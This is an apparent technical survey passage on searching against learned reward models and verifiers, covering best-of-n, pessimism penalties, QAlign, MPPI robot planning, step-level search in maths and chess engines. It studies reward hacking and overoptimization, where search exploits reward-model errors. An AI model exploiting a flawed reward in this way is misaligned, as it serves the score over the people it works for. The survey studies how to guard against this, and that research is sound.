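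where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The system draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor above, and returns the first that it accepts.

The factor grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially, so one huge score has less influence. In the two-step example with β = 0.5, the linear formula gives the odd plan 8% of the time, for a true average of 2.69, compared with 88% and −0.52 under the exponential formula. With a tiny β, the system would still choose the odd plan most of the time. But once a designer fixes β, drawing more samples only makes the system follow the target policy more closely, without weakening the guarantee. With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, and no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

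Pessimism's gains in experiments were modest. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-n using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt and the best β for each case. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n left accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 5.6% below that of the reference policy, while pessimism left it 0.9% above. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n improved on the reference policy slightly more than pessimism did, by 13.1% against 12.4% and by 12.1% against 12.0%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because each answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

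Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of penalty is too conservative, because it restrains every departure from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is wrong there. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on answers like those it has seen and badly on unusual ones, so its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then picks the answer with the highest

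score − λ · prediction error

The name comes from curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning that rewards the same kind of prediction error to encourage exploration.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, training the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. They tested it on GSM8K, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy with 512 samples.

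| Test | Best-of-n | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K the method also beat best-of-n with the best possible n, which reached 79.3%. In one case, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

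The other two rows complicate the result, because choosing by the penalty alone did better than the combination, even though it ignores quality and favors the most familiar-looking answer. On these tasks the reward model made the choice worse, and subtracting a penalty only partly corrected this. The method also depends on details whose effects are hard to predict. A larger predictor fitted the features more closely but was worse at spotting unusual answers, and predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's helped much less.

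Designers can also combine several reward models, so that a bad answer scores highly only if all of them overrate it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this with calibrated weights and also adjusts the randomness of the reference policy. The combined method reduced reward hacking on maths problems and questions about images.

### Sampling without searching for the maximum

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, drop the search for the highest score altogether. Their method, QAlign, draws samples from the reweighted distribution that solves the KL-penalized objective, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z(x), without computing the sum Z(x). The system starts with an ordinary answer and repeats these steps:

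1. Pick a random position in the current answer.
2. Have the reference policy rewrite everything after that position.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min{1, exp[(new score − old score)/β] · (old length/new length)}, and otherwise keep the old one.

The rule compares only two answers at a time, so Z(x) cancels. With β = 0.5, the system always accepts a rewrite of the same length that scores higher, and has a 14% chance of accepting one that scores a point lower. Over many steps, the distribution of answers it visits approaches the reweighted distribution. The system then takes a majority vote among them. For open-ended tasks, where no two answers match exactly, it returns the answer most similar to the others.

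Extra steps make QAlign approximate the same target more closely. By contrast, Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like the formula for QAlign's target with a β that shrinks as n grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, β falls from about 0.62 standard deviations at n = 16 to 0.37 at n = 256, so increasing n automatically gives the reward model more influence.

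Faria and Smith's main comparison used Tülu 3, an open family of language models that includes a reward model and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data. Every method used 1,024 samples per question. Weighted voting counts each sample in proportion to exp(score/β).

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
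| Weighted voting | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| DPO with majority voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

Plain majority voting, which uses no reward model, beat best-of-n by almost nine points on average, so voting may account for much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n. Majority voting on the same model is a fairer comparison, and QAlign's 4.8-point advantage there shows that the reward model contains useful information. Against DPO with voting, QAlign was ahead by six points on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, and by two on MATH500, while DPO was narrowly ahead on the other three tests. The two methods therefore seem to perform similarly, although QAlign needed no training of the policy and DPO without voting needs far less computation per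 answer.

With a reward model made for maths problems, best-of-n initially did better than QAlign on GSM8K, but its accuracy later fell. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses. Best-of-n and weighted voting lost the most accuracy there, while QAlign eventually matched majority voting.

QAlign still depends on β. Faria and Smith set it so that the system accepted about half of the rewrites. This doesn't require true outcomes, but it also doesn't show whether the reward model deserves that much trust. In the two-step example with β = 0.5, most of the reweighted distribution falls on the odd plan, so a majority vote would return that plan almost every time, and running QAlign for longer would only make that result more certain.

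## Searching several steps ahead against a learned score

Best-of-n makes one choice among finished candidates. A robot planner chooses again at every time step, and a language model can search while writing its answer. When the learned score affects a long series of choices like this, its errors have more chances to do harm.

### One cycle of a sampling planner

In model predictive control, a standard method in robotics, the controller plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Bakshi and Bose's planner uses a version called model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which finds plans by random sampling. The planner averages noisy copies of the cloned policy's 20-step plan, weighting each copy by exp(R/λ), where R is its learned return.

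Suppose a car's planner samples three plans, whose learned scores total 3, 2 and 1. The plans begin by steering 10° left, 4° left and 8° right, respectively.

| Temperature λ | Weights | Steering | Effective number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45%, 32%, 23% | 3.9° left | 2.8 |
| 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 6.9° left | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10° left | 1.0 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) divides this quantity by the total number of samples to measure how efficiently a planner uses them.

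The temperature λ sets how closely the weights follow the scores, and the number of samples sets how extreme the top scores are. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 plans scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Lowering λ and drawing more samples therefore both make the planner optimize the score more strongly. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) shows that a lower temperature brings the planner closer to the optimum of its score but requires more samples, and that the result depends on how well the sampled plans cover the near-optimal ones.

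*Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) compares MPPI with random shooting, which samples plans and takes the best one. The number of samples random shooting needs grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. MPPI does better by estimating a distribution of good plans, which combines their scores with their probability under the starting distribution. The starting policy therefore matters a great deal.

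The method works well when engineers specify the score and can trust it. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps, replanning 40 times a second. Because the method needs no derivatives, the cost function could include an abrupt penalty for leaving the track. The method can also search against a neural network fitted to preference labels.

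### Harder search on simulated robots

Bakshi and Bose compared planning with the true reward to planning with a learned one. Their planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so any difference between the two came from the reward model. They tested it on a running robot, a hopping robot, and a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window.

The two researchers used 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons for each of the running and hopping robots. These agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the running robot and 64% for the hopping robot. For the arm, a simulated labeller compared up to 2,000 pairs of clips and was right on 86–88%. The researchers also labelled some pairs themselves without knowing the true returns. They could answer "can't tell", and were right about 97% of the time when they did choose.

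The table shows the true return and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search means λ = 3, and hard search means λ = 0.01.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping robot, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
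| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

Hard search against a learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in every row. On the drawer task with human labels, hard search never opened the drawer, while the cloned policy always did. The hopping robot is a special case because hard search hurt it even with the true reward. In most of those runs the robot fell over before the episode ended, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can fail to predict such a fall.

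More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search raised the drawer return from 899 with gentle search to 948, but it still cut the plate return from 977 to 319.

The exception was the window-opening task, where search raised the return with every number of labels tested, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. This seems to be because the random noise did less harm there. On the other tasks, noise made the cloned policy's plans worse by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the reward models recovered only part of that loss by choosing among the noisy plans. On the window task, noise made the plans worse by just 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing among them gained 0.7 to 1.0.

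Within each task, the change in true return followed a curve of the form ad − bd², where d = √KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-n in language models. For the running and hopping robots, true return rose at first and then fell. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Designers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs that they kept out of training. The model fitted to the human drawer labels got 97% of its held-out pairs right, the highest accuracy of any reward model in the study, but it was the worst one to plan with.

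The 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart mattered. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result. But when they left out the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart, the drawer never opened, even though the remaining labels were all correct. A planner that makes small changes to a good plan has to choose between very similar plans, and the close pairs contained the information it needed.

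Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show how well a reward model scores the plans a planner must choose between. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on 500 simulated labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. On the hopping robot task, the correlation was 0.08 per step on the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's candidates. In 11 of 13 settings, the correlation on the candidates predicted the change in true return at the start of the search to within 6%.

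The planner failed in two ways. On the drawer task with simulated labels, the reward model's estimate for the episode rose as the true return fell. The arm had moved to a corner of the workspace that was missing from the labelled data, and the model overrated it. With human labels, and on the plate task, the estimate fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that look good when it makes them but turn out worse once it replans. In one recorded run with human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

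### A limit on how far the estimated gain can be wrong

The distance a planner moves from its starting distribution limits the damage an error can do. Suppose there are N candidate plans. Without search, each has a weight of 1/N. Search changes the weight of plan i to pᵢ, and wᵢ = N·pᵢ is the factor by which that weight has changed. Let eᵢ be the plan's learned return minus its true return. The gain from search is the weighted average return minus the plain average, so the error in the estimated gain is

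learned gain − true gain = (1/N) Σ wᵢeᵢ − (1/N) Σ eᵢ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ

The factors wᵢ average 1, so subtracting the mean error ē from every eᵢ changes nothing:

learned gain − true gain = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

|learned gain − true gain| ≤ σ · s

σ = √[(1/N) Σ (eᵢ − ē)²] and s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²]

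Here σ is the spread of the errors and s is the distance moved. An error that affects all the plans equally does no harm, because it leaves σ unchanged. The bound is tight because its two sides are equal when each plan's error is proportional to wᵢ − 1. The squared distance s² is the chi-squared divergence, which is one less than N divided by the effective number of plans. Dividing the weight equally among the best k plans gives s = √(N/k − 1).

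Suppose 256 plans have normally distributed scores with a spread of 1, and the errors have a spread of 0.3. The guaranteed gain is the learned gain minus the largest possible error.

| How the planner weights the plans | Learned gain | Distance s | Largest error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the best plan | 2.8 | 16 | 4.8 | −2.0 |
| Equal weight on the best quarter | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
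| The best possible weights | 1.80 | 2.78 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Sampling more plans makes the guarantee for the single best plan much worse. With 10,000 plans, that plan's learned gain rises to about 3.9, but the largest possible error rises to 30. The guarantee for the best quarter of plans stays the same.

Bakshi and Bose prove which weights give the strongest guarantee. These weights are zero for plans that score below a cutoff and proportional to the excess for plans that score above it. Inference-time pessimism uses the same formula for language models. The planner should choose the temperature at which λ·s = σ, a condition it can check from its own weights. If the errors are at least as spread out as the scores, no weights guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

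Search can still succeed when its guarantee is negative. In the worst case for the best of 256 plans, the reward model overrates that one plan by 4.8 and is almost exactly right about the rest. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the best plan would lose only about 0.25 of its learned gain of 2.8. Measurements at 2,042 states are consistent with this. Hard search with the usual exponential weights gained more on average than the cautious rule in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. The cautious rule, given the true error spread, never lost. A planner that chooses a new action 150 or 200 times in an episode has many chances to reach a state where hard search loses.

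The theorem covers only the choice among plans at one state, not consequences beyond the planner's horizon, which caused much of the loss on the plate task.

### Which fixes worked

In practice, the spread of the reward model's errors is unknown. Disagreement among several reward models is often used to estimate it, but this underestimated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and count how many the reward model orders correctly. If it orders 90% correctly, their formula puts the error spread at about 0.31 times the spread in scores. At 75%, the error spread rises to 0.71 times the spread in scores, and at 50% or below the planner stops searching.

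The table compares the true returns.

| Method | Running | Hopping | Drawer, simulated | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, one reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, mean of five models, chi-squared weights | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Hard search, mean of five models minus one standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
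| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

Calibration was the safest fix, and the arm succeeded in every calibrated run on the drawer and plate tasks. But calibration beat the cloned policy only on the hopping robot. With human labels, it always selected no search, so its score of 852 comes only from averaging the noisy plans. On the window task, where search helps, the conservative calibration reduced the gain.

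These results also rely on ranking the 100 pairs by true return, which nobody knows in a real deployment. When the person who had labelled the training pairs ranked them instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. A labeller can't detect a bias that the reward model learned from that same labeller. The many ties caused part of the problem, and after correcting for them the planner succeeded in all 10 runs.

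Collecting labels in the places the planner visits helped most. With 500 drawer labels, half of them on the planner's own episodes, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Subtracting the disagreement among five models raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. DAgger improves cloned policies in the same way, by collecting labels in the places the policy visits.

Three other checks suggest the problem isn't specific to this planner. When a learned model of the robot's dynamics replaced the simulator, hard search still helped with the true reward and hurt with the learned one. A reward model using camera images ranked held-out pairs as well as the original, yet hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. In best-of-n selection of single actions, choosing with a reward model trained on 500 pairs was worse than taking one random candidate once n reached 16. Choosing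 with a model trained on 2,000 pairs was better than taking a random candidate for every n.

All the experiments ran in simulation with small networks, and most results average only 10 runs. Two researchers on the project provided all the human labels, which covered two tasks. The effects may therefore differ in size in larger systems. The finding that accuracy on held-out pairs differs from accuracy on the planner's own candidates is less likely to depend on these details.

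### Step-level scores in language models

A language model can plan over the steps of a solution. It needs no simulator, because each step only adds text, but it needs a score for unfinished solutions, usually from one of two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and a process reward model judges whether the steps so far are correct. In mathematics, both usually learn from correct answers or labelled steps rather than preferences, but search can exploit their errors just as it can exploit errors in a score learned from preferences.

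Yu, Li and Wang (2025) use step-level beam search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. For instance, the language model writes 64 possible first steps, and the search keeps the eight steps the verifier scores highest. The model then writes eight continuations of each, the search again keeps the top eight of the 64, and this repeats until the solutions are complete.

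Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches it had set aside. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes a version that works in cycles. In each cycle, the search follows promising branches to an unfinished solution, adds some possible next steps, continues one of them to a finished solution, and uses that solution's score to update every branch on the way. The next cycle favours branches with high average scores but still tries some it has rarely visited.

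If a verifier identified exactly which partial solutions could still succeed, the system could act greedily on its scores, as it could with an exact advantage. Search is a way to compensate for an imperfect verifier, but it relies on the same verifier to choose which partial solutions to keep.

### How guided search falls behind

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, where the language model writes complete solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models on the MATH benchmark.

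| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling when the system could finish only one solution and worse when it could finish 32. With the outcome verifier, repeated sampling overtook search at just four solutions. The comparison favored search, which generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept and so used more computation per finished solution. Search also fell furthest behind on harder problems, where it is supposed to be most useful.

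Most failures came from the verifier's selections. In 77–89% of failed searches with the outcome verifier, the language model had written at least one step that could have led to a correct answer, but the verifier discarded every such step. With more candidates, a good one was more likely to be present, but the verifier was hardly more likely to keep it, and sometimes less likely. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be picked, improved these selections by 2 to 12 points. On the harder sets, a temperature high enough to make the choice almost uniform worked about as well as any other.

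A system that writes 32 solutions still has to pick one, and it may lose most of the advantage of repeated sampling if it can't reliably recognize the right answer. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, rather than coverage, on 23 sets of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. A method that always extended the highest-scored partial solution anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so all these methods missed correct answers that the language model could produce.

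The verifier's scores were less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n uses only the scores of finished solutions, while beam search also uses the early scores.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses mathematically how noise in step scores leads to this result. Suppose one partial solution can still succeed, and its true score is two standard deviations of noise above the others. A single bad rival outscores it 8% of the time, at least one of 15 does so 41% of the time, and at least one of 63 does so 62% of the time. A wider search usually adds good candidates too, so whether it helps depends on how often the language model writes a good step. The risk also accumulates with depth. A greedy search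 that has a 5% chance of losing its last good path at each step has only a 36% chance of still being on one after 20 steps. Keeping several partial solutions at each step lowers the risk, because the search then loses all the good ones only if enough bad ones outscore them.

Their remedy keeps a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, on the assumption that a verifier makes similar mistakes on similar texts. On 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64, one small model reached 70.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 66.4% for ordinary step-level search and 65.8% for best-of-n. With another model and a budget of 16, the diverse version reached 76.8%, but ordinary step-level search got 72.4%, worse than the 75.2% for best-of-n. Searching with the same step scores can therefore do better or worse than best-of-n, depending on how much the search relies on small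 differences between them.

Step-level scores can also help when computation is limited. In tests of agents that answer questions over many steps, *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) found that tree search without scores got 21.5% of answers exactly right, compared with 26.8% for independent attempts on the same budget. Scoring each step raised tree search's accuracy to 30.9%. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that guidance was most useful when the system could make only a few attempts.

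A table in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search for complex problems if the reward model is at least 90% accurate. The robot experiments give a reason for caution about such thresholds, because a reward model with 97% accuracy on held-out pairs produced the worst plans. A better test would measure accuracy on the partial solutions that the search generates.

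### Model predictive control for text

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, adapt the robot planner to writing. The language model writes several complete responses, and a reward model scores their segments, such as sentences in a translation. Averaging the words of several texts makes no sense, so the method instead saves the segments that score above a threshold. The language model uses them to guide its next set of responses, and better segments gradually replace the weaker saved ones.

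The method lies between choosing every token by its reward, which makes it hard to tell which tokens will matter later, and rewriting whole responses, which leaves too many possibilities to explore. With an 8-billion-parameter model, three rounds of three responses plus the initial one did better than best-of-20 and DPO on long answers, according to GPT-4. In translation from Chinese to English, the method scored 94.6 on an automatic quality measure, against 91.0 for best-of-60 and 90.2 for DPO. In translation into German, however, it scored 91.7, below the 93.5 for simple fine-tuning on good translations.

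More search stopped helping here too, as the English translations improved for three rounds and then became slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also found that neither a weaker reward model nor random noise added to the scores did much harm. But they measured the effect by average reward on long answers, and random noise is less dangerous than a consistent error that a search can exploit.

### When a reliable checker makes the final decision

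Search can benefit more from extra attempts when something other than a learned model decides what counts as success. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed this with plain repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a set of real software problems with automatic tests, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On mathematical word problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as attempts increased from 100 to 10,000. But without an automatic checker to identify the correct answers, choosing by reward model or majority vote improved accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

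Theorem provers combine a learned guide with an exact checker. In *VERITAS* (2026), a learned critic gives each unfinished proof a value between 0 and 1, which helps decide where to search next. The proof language Lean then checks every candidate. If a candidate fails, the system keeps the confirmed steps before the failing line and continues from there. An error by the critic can waste computation or delay a proof, but it cannot make the system accept an invalid one.

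Additional search then tends to help for longer, although each increase in computation brings a smaller gain. *OProver* (2026) found such diminishing returns when a language model used Lean's error messages to repair its proofs. The success rate levelled off on easier benchmarks, but on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it kept rising fairly steadily throughout the range tested. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a group of recent provers that use their computation for larger searches of this kind, including AlphaProof, which combines search with large-scale reinforcement learning.

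*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compared the true reward with a learned critic as guides for the same tree-search method on reasoning problems. With the true reward, results kept rising as the search budget grew, but with the critic, one measure peaked before the largest budget on two of the benchmarks. The averages across benchmarks still rose with the critic, though by much less, so searching more with a learned guide does not always become harmful within a practical budget.

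A search can also recover from unreliable intermediate scores if its final score is reliable and it can go back to earlier stages. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) describes a method for generating images and planning the movements of several robots. Approximate scores guide the intermediate stages, while a final reward, computed without approximation, determines what the method aims for. Because the method can undo earlier stages, it continued to benefit from more computation after methods that only move forward had levelled off. For some of the images, the final reward was HPSv2, itself a model trained on human preferences, so a search that reaches its target exactly can still overoptimize that reward.

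## What looking ahead adds to capability

When a learned score is flawed, it is hard to tell how much search would have helped if the score had been right. Board games avoid this problem because the rules decide who won, and a system can't exploit them. Comparing a system's play with and without search therefore gives a fair measure of what looking ahead adds.

### Chess with and without search

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its policy network suggests moves, its value network estimates who is winning, and a tree search combines the two. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses the same design. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included both engines with parts of the design switched off. The table shows Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead predicts an average score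 of about 91%.

| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | Search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With only the value network, the engine looks one move ahead by trying each legal move and picking the one that leaves the opponent in the worst position, as the network rates it. Full search adds another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, so they would be expected to average 94% and 93%, respectively, against the same engine without search. Leela's value network alone comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a good enough judgment can make up for most of what a weaker system gains from search.

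Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to judge moves directly. Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15 billion labels. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the same time limit it had when producing the labels. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network found the whole solution 95.4% of the time, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%).

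Its Lichess rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The network doesn't search, but its labels came from Stockfish, an engine that does, and producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what planning produces, not that good play needs no planning. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than the engine that supplied the labels. Similarly, a system that only learns human judgments is unlikely to become much better than its judges.

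Greedy play also had a weakness in won positions. Stockfish's labels gave every forced win a value of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves scored no higher than one in five. The network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and sometimes drew or lost. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. Equal values are correct if delay doesn't matter, but a system that breaks ties at random won't reliably progress toward checkmate.

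### Paying for foresight during training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and varied the size of the search from one position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training cut the run-time computation needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

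At that rate, a hundred times the training would allow a system to use 225 times less computation per move. That tradeoff makes sense for a system that will make a great many decisions, but not for one that faces a few hard ones. Jones points out that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work in which strength grew similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this result concerns only training, not its tradeoff with search.

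Even the Hex networks that played without search had learned from games played with search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the use of search in training from its use in play. They studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment, on eight tasks, including Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, simulated robots and Go on a small board. In the table, a random policy scores 0% and the full system scores 100%.

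| What the system uses search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one step of lookahead | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at run time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which gave the policy better examples to learn from and took it to more useful states. Search at run time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Go and the box-pushing puzzles.

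### How often one step is enough

Some tasks need little foresight, even in training. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, gridworlds and a set of generated video games. They calculated each action's Q-value under a random policy, which is the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the end. Picking the action with the highest such value in every state was optimal in 104 of the environments.

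PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Acting greedily on these values fails when an action is good only if the right choices follow. Suppose a system can take a safe route worth 3, or cross a bridge and then make three choices between two options, where only one sequence of choices is worth anything, and it is worth 10. Random choices succeed one time in eight, so crossing the bridge has a value of 1.25 and the system takes the safe route. If it plans the crossing and the next choice together, the best value rises to 2.5, still less than 3. If it plans one more choice, the value rises to 5 and the system crosses.

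Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a measure of difficulty, the effective horizon. Their algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one at random m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A possible actions there are Aᵏ sequences. Each trial lasts up to T steps, and the system repeats the process for each of its T decisions, so the total experience required is

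T · Aᵏ · m · T = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest possible value of the exponent k + log_A m, where m is large enough to give at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the worst case, the system may have to try about half of all complete action sequences, so the experience required grows with Aᵀ, where A is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst case is about 10²⁵ steps of experience. Because H is at most 10.2, the requirement falls to about 180 million steps, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

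Delaying rewards doesn't by itself make the effective horizon long. If every correct action earns a point, awarding all the points at the end leaves the totals unchanged, and playing randomly after each possible first action still shows which one is better. But if a single reward depends on 20 correct two-way choices in a row, random play after a correct first choice succeeds only once in about 524,000 attempts, so the effective horizon is nearly as long as the task. Planning is therefore most valuable when success depends on an exact sequence of later actions.

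This is encouraging for learned judgments, because people who rate an action by what a mediocre system will probably do next, as the dog trainers in the earlier experiment seemed to do, may still rank the available actions correctly. However, the measure covers only deterministic environments with a fixed set of actions, and the environments tested lasted at most 200 steps. It also leaves out a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

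### Why a short horizon can win

So far the planner has had the true rules or plenty of experience. With a model estimated from limited data, looking further ahead can make a system worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse a planner that knows the rewards but has to estimate what each action leads to from n samples of every action in every state. The task has a true discount factor γ_eval, and the planner may use a smaller one, γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

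(γ_eval − γ)R / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] · √[log(2SAN/δ)/(2n)]

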